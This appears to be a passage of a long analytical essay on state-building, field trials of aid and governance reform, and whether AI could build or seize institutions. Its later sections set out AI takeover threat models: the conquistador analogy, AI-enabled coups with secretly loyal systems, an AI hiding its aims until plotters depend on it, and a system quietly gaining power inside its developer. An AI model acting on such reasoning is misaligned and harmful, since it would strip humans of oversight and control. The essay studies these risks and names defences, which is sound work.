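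Andrews found the same pattern across 31 African countries in *How Far Have Public Financial Management Reforms Come in Africa?* (2010). Governments were better at preparing budgets than at carrying them out, and practice lagged behind law. Reforms also went further where they involved only a few officials, such as those in a central budget office, than where they required changes from staff across the government.

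The difference between a B and a C is modest, and practice might take longer to improve. Money did move more efficiently through Mozambique's new system. But the reforms had improved the parts of the system that powerful people had least reason to resist. The assessors had noted that powerful state companies barely reported what they spent. In 2016 the public learned that state-owned companies had borrowed more than $1 billion under secret government guarantees, and the country soon defaulted.

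Results can also stay the same while spending rises. In 1996 researchers found that 48 percent of teachers were absent from the rural government schools they surveyed in several Indian states. India then launched a national programme that paid for buildings, training and more teachers. Enrolment rose, but when the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48 percent.

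### How slowly does a state become capable?

Pritchett and colleagues estimated how long weak states would need to catch up with Singapore. They took three ratings of government performance in 2008, assumed each country had started from nothing at independence, and calculated its average progress per year. On one scale, where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar scored 2.5. It had gained at most 1.5 points in the 60 years since independence, or 0.025 a year, and at that rate would need another 300 years to gain the remaining 7.5. For the 15 weakest countries, the estimates averaged 672 years across the three ratings.

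These figures are not forecasts. Singapore itself became highly capable within a few decades, and the estimates depend on when each country became independent. Haiti's is 1,768 years partly because it became independent in 1804. A country with the same score that became independent in 1960 would appear to be improving four times as fast. A second calculation avoids this problem by using ratings of bureaucratic quality and corruption from 1985 to 2009. The median country made no progress on either. Raters may have become stricter over time, which would hide some improvement, but the results give little support to reformers who promise a transformed civil service in five years.

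Such promises may do harm. The same researchers' *Capability Traps?* (2010) introduced the term "premature load bearing" for what happens when people expect too much of a new organisation too soon. The organisation fails under the strain and may end up less capable than before.

Suppose a new customs service collects a 5 percent duty on all imports. A merchant importing goods worth $10,000 can save at most $500 by bribing an officer. If the government then raises the duty on finished clothes to 40 percent but leaves the duty on cloth at 5 percent, an officer who records $10,000 worth of clothes as cloth saves the merchant $3,500. Officers who would have refused a share of $500 may accept a share of $3,500. Once most of them do, an honest officer has less reason to keep refusing, and senior officials may come to depend on their share of the bribes. Lowering the duty later will not necessarily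 make the service honest again.

The Afghan army is a plausible example of an organisation given too much to do too soon, since its way of fighting required aircraft and maintenance crews it could not provide. But it is easy to reach that conclusion after a collapse. Organisations also learn mostly from real work, as Nelson argued, so protecting a new court from difficult cases indefinitely would not help it either. The practical advice is to start with tasks an organisation can already manage and add harder ones as it improves, which requires someone to judge its abilities honestly.

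The researchers favour changing what donors reward. One proposal, Cash on Delivery, would have donors pay a government for each agreed result, such as children who can read, and leave the method to the government. But a government that can report policemen who don't exist can also report false test scores. In *Building State Capability* (2017), Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock advise reformers to start with a problem that local officials want to solve and try small changes until something works.

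### Elected councils in 500 Afghan villages

Pritchett and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate a theory. Comparisons between countries are not much better evidence, because outsiders often choose to work in the hardest places. Randomised trials avoid this problem. If a lottery decides which villages receive a programme, the other villages show what would probably have happened without it.

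The National Solidarity Programme, Afghanistan's largest development programme, provided such a test. Between 2003 and 2013 it set up about 32,000 village councils and paid for nearly 65,000 small projects (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, *Randomized Impact Evaluation of Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme*, 2013). Villagers elected each council by secret ballot, with seats for both men and women. The council then chose projects and received a grant of $200 per household, up to $60,000.

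In 2007 there was not enough money for every village, so the researchers held a lottery among 500 villages in ten districts. Half joined the programme that year and the other half had to wait until 2012. Interviewers held more than 25,000 household interviews in total in 2007, 2009 and 2011. *The National Solidarity Programme* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2015) gives the results for 2011, when almost all the projects were complete.

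| Outcome | Difference in villages with the programme, 2011 |
|---|---|
| Use of protected drinking water | 15 percent higher |
| Use of electricity | 26 percent higher |
| Access to irrigation | No detectable difference |
| New people among the main village decision-makers | No detectable difference |
| Men's satisfaction with village leaders' work | 8 percent lower |
| Men's acceptance of women on village councils | 22 percent higher |
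| Women's participation in settling disputes | 21 percent higher |

The villages got wells and electricity, but the same men largely stayed in charge. Dissatisfaction with leaders' recent decisions almost doubled among male villagers. Beath and colleagues suspect that having two councils, one elected and one customary, made it unclear who was responsible for what. Their experiment with food aid supports this explanation. More food reached the needy where the elected council was clearly in charge of it, but creating an elected council led to more embezzlement where nobody had settled which leaders were in charge. The Afghan government's programme office disputed the finding that local governance had suffered.

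The trial also tested the American theory that public services would win Afghans over to their government. In 2009, with most projects still unfinished, people in the programme villages had a higher opinion of the government. By 2011 most of that goodwill had faded, although the wells and power lines remained. The programme had no detectable effect on how often villagers reported attacks. The sample left out southern provinces such as Kandahar and Helmand, where the war was worst, so this was a comparatively easy test of the theory.

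The changes for women lasted better. Men's acceptance of women in local government grew between the two surveys, and women travelled outside their villages more often. The programme had required women to vote, sit on councils and help manage projects, so men saw women do these things for several years. This is evidence that outsiders can change expectations as well as appearances.

### Eleven years in Sierra Leone

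Sierra Leone's GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio) programme followed a similar plan after the country's civil war. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) studied 236 villages in two districts, half of which were chosen by lottery to join. Each village that joined received grants of about $4,667, or $100 per household, and roughly six months of help from a trained organiser, spread over three and a half years. Women and young men had to help run the projects, and one of the three signatories to the village bank account had to be a woman.

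The researchers observed how villagers behaved as well as asking them questions. After the programme ended, they offered every village vouchers for building materials if it raised some money of its own, asked it to choose between two gifts, and gave it a valuable item to allocate. They recorded who spoke, who decided and who benefited. They had also committed in advance to a list of measures. Without that list, they write, they could have picked results to support either of two opposite conclusions about the programme's effect on institutions.

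The programme ran well. Villagers confirmed 86.5 percent of the 273 payments the researchers checked. But women who had helped manage projects were no more likely to attend or speak at later meetings, and villages with the new committees raised no more money for the building materials. Chiefs had as much control over these committees as over similar bodies in other villages.

Some critics thought four years was too short for institutions to change. Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Run Effects of Aid*, went back to all 236 villages in 2016, eleven years after the programme began. They combined dozens of measures into two indices, one for projects, public goods and economic activity, and one for institutions. In 2009 the programme had raised the first by 0.298 standard deviations and the second by 0.028, too small to distinguish from zero. In 2016 the effects were 0.204 on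 the first index and 0.066 on the second.

The first result is impressive for such a poor country. Programme villages had, on average, 3.5 of 12 common facilities, such as latrines and grain-drying floors, in working order, while the others had 2.5. The effect on institutions was now statistically significant but still tiny. On a typical measure, it would move a village from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. It isn't clear that the effect had grown, because the difference between the 2009 and 2016 estimates could be due to chance. About half of the programme villages had also received further grants after 2010.

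The programme's effect on the form of local institutions faded. In 2009, programme villages were about 40 percentage points more likely than others to have a village committee, but by 2016 the gap had fallen to 17 points. When the researchers asked 126 experts to predict the long-run results, policymakers in Sierra Leone were consistently more optimistic than academics and overestimated what the programme would achieve.

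### A thousand dollars in eastern Congo

*Exporting Democratic Practices* (2019), by Macartan Humphreys, Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra and Peter van der Windt, reports a more direct test of who decides. An aid programme had given 1,250 villages in eastern Congo two years of practice in electing committees and choosing projects together. The researchers then arranged for 457 villages, some from the programme and some not, to receive $1,000 each with almost no conditions. They watched how each village decided to use the money and whether its leaders kept any of it.

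They found no evidence that the programme's two years of practice had made villages more democratic in choosing how to spend the money, or their leaders more honest with it. The villagers had followed democratic procedures while an aid agency required them, but apparently did not keep using them for money that came without that requirement.

### Why did training in Liberia work?

A cheaper programme in Liberia had better results. Land disputes were common there after the civil wars, and the courts were weak. *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?* (2014), by Christopher Blattman, Alexandra Hartman and Robert Blair, studies workshops that taught people to negotiate, mediate and control their tempers. The workshops were held in 86 towns chosen at random from 246, and about 15 percent of adults in those towns attended. A year later, those towns had resolved more of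 their land disputes and had less violence over them than the other towns. People who had not attended benefited too.

Three years after the training, the trained towns still had far fewer violent disputes. But the campaign had some bad effects. At first, those towns had more punishment outside the law. In the later survey, residents with political connections felt more secure in their property, while those with fewer connections felt less secure.

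The Liberian campaign taught a skill that people could use at once in quarrels they already wanted to end, rather than creating a committee that competed with existing leaders. Someone who learns to negotiate calmly can benefit even if the neighbours have not changed, whereas a woman who speaks up at a meeting gains little if the chief still decides. Trainees could also see quickly whether the method worked. These differences probably explain the success, though the trial did not test them separately. The campaign changed how people settled disputes without taking power from anyone, and the most powerful residents seem to have gained the most from it.

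### From villages to nations

These trials don't show that outsiders can never change institutions. They involved village councils, which are very different from supreme courts, and the grants lasted only a few years, while the Habsburg Empire shaped people's expectations of officials over generations. Researchers can't run the same kind of trial on national constitutions, because nobody can assign those by lottery.

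The trials may even have been too mild to show what reform can do. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel contrast their result with India, where the law reserves some village council seats and leadership posts for women and long-excluded castes. These quotas shifted public spending towards what those groups wanted. Indian councils are permanent parts of the state with substantial budgets, so a woman who leads one has real power. GoBifo encouraged villages to include women but did not challenge the chiefs. Many villages in Sierra Leone also already had a development committee, so the programme had less to add.

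In other respects, though, national reform is harder. A minister who lives on bribes cannot tolerate an honest prosecutor the way a chief could tolerate a committee that managed $5,000. Village reform is also easier because villagers know each other and can see whether a well works. If outsiders could hardly change who made decisions in villages, they have little reason to expect that a few years of training and grants will do so in a capital city. The follow-up in Sierra Leone also weakens the objection about time, because it found only a very small effect after eleven years.

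Villages also depend on national institutions. The Afghan trial made more men willing to accept women in local government, but whatever those men think, the Taliban have excluded women from almost all public office since 2021.

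## Could an AI build working institutions from scratch?

The Americans who ran Iraq after the invasion had limits that a very capable AI might not have. Many of them stayed for three months, and few knew the law they were replacing. An AI could read the whole Iraqi civil code in Arabic within minutes and keep working on it for years. How much this would help depends on why earlier attempts failed and on whether the institutions are for people or for other AIs, because two copies of the same AI may not need a court to make them keep a promise.

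### Which failures could a better builder avoid?

Some earlier attempts failed because their builders knew too little or acted too slowly, but others would have run into trouble however clever their builders were. The last column of the table is a judgment, since no AI has tried to build a state.

| Cause of failure | Example | Would more knowledge and speed remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff leave before they learn the job | Only seven people served for the whole of the occupation government in Iraq | Largely |
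| Builders do not know local law and politics | An American drafter called a basic idea of Iraq's civil code "medieval" | Largely |
| Nobody checks what is happening | The Afghan payroll listed 112,924 police the day before the government fell | Partly, because people who profit from false records will keep falsifying them |
| Supporting institutions are missing | The Afghan army depended on foreign maintenance crews | Partly, because people still need years to learn skilled work |
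| Powerful people would lose by the reform | President Karzai had an aide released within hours of his arrest for corruption | Mostly not |
| People doubt that the builder will stay | Afghan districts surrendered without a fight in 2021 | Only if people believe the AI's promises |
| People do not accept the builder's right to rule | Few Afghans were willing to die for the republic | Not by itself |

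Staff turnover is the easiest of these problems to solve. Companies replace AI models often, but a new model can start with its predecessor's complete records, which no official leaving Baghdad could hand over. An AI would also be better at monitoring. It could have compared the Afghan payroll with phone records and fuel deliveries, and would probably have noticed that tens of thousands of police were missing. Most of the flaws on SIGAR's list are likewise problems of technique, but SIGAR warns against assuming that better technique can make up for "fundamental flaws in a mission's premise".

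Opposed interests are much harder to deal with. Suppose a minister collects $10 million a year in bribes from traders, and honest courts would be worth $30 million a year to them. Both sides would gain if the traders paid the minister $15 million a year to let the courts work. But once the courts are honest, the traders can stop paying and the minister can no longer punish them. He foresees this and refuses. Intelligence helps to find such a deal, but it does not make the traders' promise believable. An AI could guarantee the payments itself, but only if the minister trusted it and expected it to be in charge ten years later.

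Ordinary people face a similar decision. A witness who testifies against a local strongman might gain 10 if the court survives and lose 90 if it closes and he returns for revenge. She should testify only if she thinks the court has more than a 90 percent chance of surviving. An AI could sincerely intend to protect the court for a century and still not persuade her, because she has to judge whether the AI is telling the truth and whether anybody will switch it off.

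The AI would have some advantages over a foreign army here. It would have no voters at home to tire of the war, and it would not have to change its plans every four years. But the most convincing way to show that it keeps its promises is to keep them for years, and thinking faster would not shorten that time.

Good performance can also earn some legitimacy. An AI judge might match the speed and reputation for honesty that drew Afghans to the Taliban's courts, but those courts also relied on familiar religious law and armed men. Goodwill can fade, as it did in the Afghan village trial. Some people might object to an AI ruling them however well it governed, and nobody knows how common or lasting that objection would be.

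### Could an AI know enough to plan a society?

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument that central planners cannot know enough. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Many people each hold a little of it, and no central office could collect it all before it went out of date. Prices let people benefit from such knowledge without collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less, though few of them know the cause.

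The political scientist James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that officials simplify a society so that they can count and tax it, and then plan as if the simplified version were the real one. In the 1970s Tanzania's government moved millions of people into planned villages, often far from the fields they knew how to farm. Scott thought that schemes like this failed because they ignored practical skill, which people learn from local experience and can hardly put into words.

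The economist Christopher Coyne applied this reasoning to state-building in *After War* (2008). He argued that scholars know a good deal about what a successful democracy looks like but very little about how to create one. An occupier can copy the constitution of a country where people are used to cooperating and compromising, but it does not know how to produce those habits.

A very capable AI would weaken much of this argument. It could talk separately with every farmer in a province, in the farmer's own dialect, and do so again the next month. Much of the information that Hayek thought no office could gather now passes through phones and payment systems. Eggertsson recalls that supporters of central planning wrongly expected computers to make it possible to manage an economy scientifically. The failure of 1970s computers to do this is weak evidence about a very capable AI, because those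 computers could not interview anybody.

But the farmers might lie, because a farmer who expects a tax on his harvest has a reason to understate it, whoever is asking. Better questions and satellite photographs would catch some of the lies, but part of the knowledge problem is a conflict of interests. People also learn some things only by trying them, such as whether two rival clans can run an irrigation canal together. Elinor Ostrom thought a central authority usually could not design good rules for shared resources, so she recommended arrangements that let local people learn and adapt. An AI that took this advice would have to leave some decisions to them.

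The AI might first test thousands of possible rules in simulation. *Law in Silico* (2025) describes an artificial society in which language models act as citizens, write new laws, judge cases and set penalties. Researchers can give it a real country's criminal code or an invented one. Nelson thought reformers lacked this kind of laboratory. But a law that works on simulated citizens will work on real ones only if they respond the same way, and real people may look for loopholes that the simulation left out.

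Experiments on real people are more reliable and much slower. The margin of error in a trial like the one in Sierra Leone shrinks with the square root of the number of villages, so an AI that used a hundred times as many could cut it to about a tenth and distinguish a tiny effect on local institutions from none. But using more villages would not shorten the eleven-year wait for long-term results.

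### What would copies of one AI need institutions for?

People need institutions partly because they want different things and cannot read each other's minds. Contracts and courts make promises believable, auditors and police find out who has broken the rules, and judges settle disputes. Elections or rules of inheritance decide who takes over when a leader dies or loses support.

Copies of one model that all wanted the same outcome could manage with simpler institutions. If two copies both want a bridge finished as soon as possible, neither has a reason to break a promise about who will pour the concrete. They would still need to check each other's work, because a copy can make a mistake and an outsider can tamper with it. They would also need a way to settle disagreements, since a copy that has surveyed the north bank may recommend a different design from one that has surveyed the south.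 Succession would mostly be an issue when a new version arrived. It might not want quite what the old one wanted, and the old copies would have to decide whether to hand over control.

Many people who worry about an AI takeover think shared goals would make most human institutions unnecessary among AIs. A company can copy one model millions of times and give every copy the same further training. On this view, it makes more sense to treat the copies as a single agent than to treat a nation as one.

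Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, objects that this assumes too much. He compares it to talking about "the military" as if it were one person who could decide to stage a coup, when the hard part of a coup is getting many people to act together. He thinks a billion copies of some future model would also have to organise themselves, escape detection and keep control afterwards.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the copies would really share goals. Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. They could still be rivals, as identical twins are when each wants to win the same race. Copies would compete if each wanted its own task to succeed, but they would work together if they all wanted the same thing to happen in the world.

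### Can copies be rivals?

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested agents in a situation where one agent's survival could conflict with another's. Five agents running on the same model shared a simulated lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needed seven units of fish per round and dropped out for good if neither its catch nor its savings covered this. In some runs the agents could also write laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them.

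When fish were plentiful, lawmaking seemed to help. Groups with laws got through all 12 rounds without anybody starving in 75.0 percent of runs, compared with 52.5 percent for groups without laws. Each figure comes from only 40 runs, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five, groups with laws got through without anybody starving in 2.5 percent of runs, and groups without laws never did.

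Agents in these groups often proposed laws that would expel a member, which could have left enough fish for the rest. But when a preview of the law named the agent to be expelled, only 1.6 percent of these proposals passed. Although the agents were copies of each other, their votes depended on which copy would be expelled. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own bill 85 percent of the time when the bill turned out to expel another agent, but 3 percent of the time when it turned out to expel the agent that proposed it.

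However, the rivalry was easy to change. In a separate test, one sentence of framing could raise agents' willingness to vote for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. Groups that started with a common reserve of 100 units survived the worst shortage in 27.5 percent of runs, nearly always by voting to share the reserve and keeping all five members. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) also found that starting instructions mattered. Groups told to be altruistic did best where a shared resource grew slowly, while mixed groups did best where it grew fast. Whether copies cooperate may therefore depend more on who writes their instructions than on their being copies.

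Telling a model that it is playing against itself can make it less cooperative. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 play a repeated game in which each received ten points a round and could put some into a shared pot. Both had instructions to prioritise collective welfare. GPT-4o put in 2.3 fewer points on average when the researchers told it, falsely, that the other player was also GPT-4o. With reworded and simpler instructions the difference shrank to 0.5 points, so the lower cooperation is not a stable trait.

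Even copies of a model with the same interests can fail to coordinate. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each model only that the other players were running the same model, and let it choose once, without communication. They scored results so that 1 is the best joint outcome and 0 is a standard benchmark for players who cannot coordinate. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored a perfect 1 in five of seven types of two-player game. Many smaller models did well when both players had to pick the same action, but several scored below −0.5 when the players had to pick different ones, because the two copies reasoned alike and tended to make the same choice.

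The smaller models did even worse in teams of two or three with three options, where most scores fell below zero. The researchers did not test the strongest models in teams because of the cost. In practice, copies that can communicate could avoid much of this trouble by sharing a list of who does what.

### Contracts, punishment and norms among AIs

Agents with conflicting interests need something more like a legal system. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues gave six models the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which each player gains by being selfish, but all do better if everyone cooperates. They told each model to maximise its own points, and tried several arrangements that might encourage cooperation. The table gives the average result on a scale from 0 (everyone is selfish) to 100 (everyone cooperates).

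| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Partners change each round, but players can see a partner's past behaviour | 23 to 32 |
| The same partners play repeatedly | 59 |
| Players can let a mediator decide for them | 70 |
| Players can sign contracts that pay them for cooperating | 80 |

In theory, a version of each arrangement can sustain full cooperation, but general selfishness also remains an equilibrium, as general disobedience did in the earlier example of the weak courts. The contracts worked so well partly because the experiment's software made every payment automatically, whereas people need courts and bailiffs to enforce payment. The result is good evidence that AI agents will use enforcement that somebody else provides, but not that they can create it. They might create some of it more easily than people do, by handing money to a program that pays out when a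 condition is met, but this would work only for conditions the program can check.

An earlier experiment let agents enforce cooperation themselves. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play 15 rounds of a game in which each received 20 tokens per round and could contribute them to a common project. The agents also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without that power. Llama-3.3-70B almost always joined the group with enforcement and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people had contributed in a similar experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, joined the group with enforcement 28 percent of the time and contributed only 5.4 tokens.

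Those models are now old, and reasoning at length may not have been the main cause. Tewolde and colleagues found that, without anything to encourage cooperation, newer models acted selfishly whether or not they reasoned first. This supports Barnett's side of the argument, at least for agents told to look after themselves.

Agents can also turn enforcement against their rivals. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report each other for breaking rules, and at first a single report was enough to remove the accused. In one set of tests, half the agents ran on models that the researchers had trained on bad advice or insecure code. In two of three simulated settings, where agents competed to market products or to run the most popular chatbot, the badly trained agents made so many false accusations that good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. The governor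 of Kandahar had used American forces against his rivals in much the same way.

In the third setting, a shared fishery, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, because overfishing by others hurt them too. The researchers then tried rules that tracked each agent's reliability and penalised repeated false reports increasingly heavily. The best version removed half as many good agents while removing the same share of bad ones.

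Human reformers can rarely make this kind of progress, because no country can replay its last ten years under another criminal code. Ye and Steinhardt could restart the same simulated society with a different rule and compare the results. Institutions for AIs might therefore improve much faster than institutions for people, at least in settings that a simulation reproduces well.

It is harder to tell whether agents that behave alike have formed a norm. People who share a norm expect others to follow it and think they ought to. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) therefore asked 12 agents after each of 20 rounds what contribution to a common pot was typical and what was right. Among agents that could talk and choose their partners, the spread of answers about what was typical fell from about 0.99 to 0.13 points on a ten-point scale. The spread of answers about what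 was right fell less, from 1.04 to 0.37.

So the agents agreed more about what others did than about what they should do. Such a group may cooperate mainly by imitation, which could make it easier for a few defectors to change everyone's behaviour. But the models were small and fairly old. Just asking them about their expectations also raised their contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 points, so the questions partly created the agreement they were used to measure.

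Much larger groups have interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents there for a month and found that they adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds, in more than 4 million posts, many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities. But people may have been directing some of the accounts. Language models are also trained on many human arguments from internet forums, so the agents may be repeating norms that people developed.

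### Can a thousand agents work together?

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Dozens of agents did the work with direction from one researcher.

Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and the others could see which parts were ready to prove.

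Barnett was therefore right that copies with a common task still have to organise themselves. But the solution was software, and nobody had to persuade the agents to accept it. In a later experiment, 1,000 agents repeated the proof in 28.7 hours without that platform or a researcher's direction, though they started with 47 results from the earlier work. The researchers appointed one agent as leader and the rest as helpers, and gave them a shared database, which the agents used to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

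Agents may also coordinate when nobody intends them to. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an August 2026 report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used a shared message board.

Neither case is evidence that AIs can create lasting institutions. The agents that proved the theorem had a fixed goal, a leader or a researcher to direct them, and a program that could verify proofs. They had no scarce resource to fight over, and their work ended with the proof. Agents can share information on a message board without having to accept rulings against their own interests. Lasting institutions also have to survive changes of membership. Most of the laboratory games ended within 20 rounds, and none tested whether a newer model would follow rules an older one had made.

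## Could an AI take control of institutions that already work?

An AI that gained control of a working tax office would avoid most of the obstacles to transplanting an institution, because the office would already have experienced clerks, complete files, courts and banks to rely on, and taxpayers who expect penalties if they don't pay. The Americans had much of this advantage in Japan after 1945, when they governed through the existing ministries, and gave much of it up in Iraq by dissolving the army.

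Powerful people might still object, and whoever runs the tax office now would have a reason to. Whoever captures an institution also inherits its limits. For example, people who pay a normal tax bill without thinking might refuse to pay one that took everything they own. Capture is fast only if staff and the public keep obeying after control changes hands, and many people in history have counted on that.

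### Conquerors who gave orders through emperors

In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used three conquests to argue that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes take over a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, took the Aztec emperor Moctezuma hostage in his capital, Tenochtitlan, and for a time ruled the city through him. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor, Atahualpa. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, although some of his enemies had more cannons.

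Kokotajlo attributes these victories to somewhat better technology and more experience with diplomacy in unfamiliar places. He infers that an AI would not need godlike weapons to take over. It might advise one side in a human conflict and end up as the real ruler of the winning side. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as mostly persuading people to obey. Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, until people follow the conqueror because they expect everyone else to.

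Historians put more weight on those allies. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards joined the final assault on Tenochtitlan alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, so at most about one attacker in eighty was Spanish. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) stresses that many of these peoples were already enemies of the Aztecs and had their own reasons to fight. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's account, but it means Cortés depended on a large, discontented population that was already there.

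Disease is a more serious objection. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor, who had ruled for less than three months. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir in the 1520s. Their deaths led to the civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that even after losing 90 percent of their people, both empires would have vastly outnumbered the invaders. But an empire's strength also depends on people agreeing whom to obey, and an epidemic that kills a ruler and his heir can destroy that agreement.

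Kokotajlo also replies that disease did not help Afonso. This is fair, although Afonso captured ports, not whole empires, and his attack on Aden in 1513 failed. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

The cases also show how long borrowed authority can last. Atahualpa's subjects brought gold and silver from across the empire on his orders even while he was a prisoner. In Tenochtitlan, ruling through Moctezuma worked for about seven months, until Spanish troops massacred people at a festival. The city rose against them, and Moctezuma could no longer calm it. In Peru, the Spaniards crowned Manco Inca as a puppet, but he rebelled in 1536, and they did not fully control the region until 1572.

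The Spaniards gained more lasting power by taking over institutions below the emperor. The Incas had required communities to send workers in rotation for public projects. In 1573 the Spaniards turned this duty into the mining *mita*, which made many communities send a seventh of their adult men each year to the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Local headmen supplied the workers. The draft served the Spaniards instead of the Incas for 239 years, until 1812.

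Peru's *mita*, a forced-labour draft for the mines, may still be harming the districts it drew on. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared districts on either side of the draft's old boundary. Households on the *mita* side consumed about 25 percent less, and stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common among their children. She attributes this to patterns of land ownership and to poorer public services. A study of 500 indigenous settlements, described in a post on the political economy blog Broadstreet, found instead that the effects of forced labour had mostly faded. According to the post, the system was also built on older institutions and needed a good deal of indigenous collaboration.

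### Why plotters need so many people

Coups are a closer parallel, because plotters usually want to keep the state's organisations and change only who commands them. If they succeed, most officials keep their jobs and report to a new minister. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded.

Coup plotters are usually a small part of the army, so they need the rest to join them or stay out of the way. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers mainly want to avoid fighting each other, so they support whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain. In Spain in February 1981, rebel officers held the parliament at gunpoint, but King Juan Carlos told the armed forces on television to uphold the constitution. Most of the army stayed loyal,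 and the coup failed within a day.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, also starts from coups without AI in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). *AI-enabled coups* (2025), the paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that he discusses there, argues that AI could weaken an old safeguard. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them refuse. If AI systems did that work, plotters would need far fewer people.

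The paper describes three dangers. The head of a state or company could insist on AI systems that are loyal to one person instead of to the law. Somebody with access to a system's training could give it a secret loyalty, which it would keep after a government put it to work. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems much more capable than anyone else's. The paper recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, checking them for hidden loyalties, and making sure that no small group controls the most capable ones.

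A seizure of power is more likely to succeed if obedient AI systems replace some of the people it depends on. Suppose it needs ten commanders, and each has an 80 percent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, all ten will go along about 11 percent of the time. If AI systems replace eight of them, the chance rises to 64 percent. Real officers watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, but every person who might refuse is still a risk to the plotters.

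The same replacement could make a coup harder. If all eight systems were copies of a model that reliably refused unlawful orders, all eight would refuse. Using copies turns many separate decisions into one, so the outcome depends heavily on how the developer trained the model and who can change it.

A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that human plotters could easily lose control to the AI. Plotters who use AI because they cannot trust people would have few people left to keep the AI in check. An AI with aims of its own might therefore help people stage a coup and then keep the power for itself. It would need to hide its aims only until the plotters depended on it.

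An AI could begin by gaining power inside the company that built it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) observe that companies will first use their most advanced systems internally, where outsiders see little of what the systems do. A system that secretly pursued its own goals could gain access and resources while helping to develop its successors. A company could also gain enough power, unnoticed, to threaten democratic institutions. Stix and colleagues recommend internal oversight boards and confidential disclosure to governments. An AI that controlled a company would still be some way from controlling a country, because judges and soldiers don't have to follow the company's orders.

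### What happens if a state stops needing its people?

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of the state without a coup. In their view, governments serve citizens partly because citizens can vote and partly because governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because citizens have had it in every state so far.

Taxes are the first example. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, so the government has a strong interest in keeping them healthy, educated and employed. If AI did most of the work, more tax would come from the companies that owned the AI, and a government could neglect its citizens without losing much revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil money and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The Afghan republic, which got most of its budget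 from foreign donors, had similarly little interest in its taxpayers.

The evidence from oil is mixed. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and mineral wealth to make them less democratic. But even the richest oil state still needs guards and officials. If AI replaced workers, police and officials at about the same time, the effect on democracy could be much larger than oil's.

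Police and soldiers also limit a government's power, because they can refuse to attack their neighbours. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march past, and the regime collapsed within weeks. Automated forces might not refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government prevent protests.

Human officials influence how the law is applied. A caseworker can overlook a late form, and a judge can read a harsh statute narrowly. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could take over much of this work and also draft the laws, which might become too complicated for people to understand without AI help. Members of parliament would still vote, but they might depend on AI to explain the bills.

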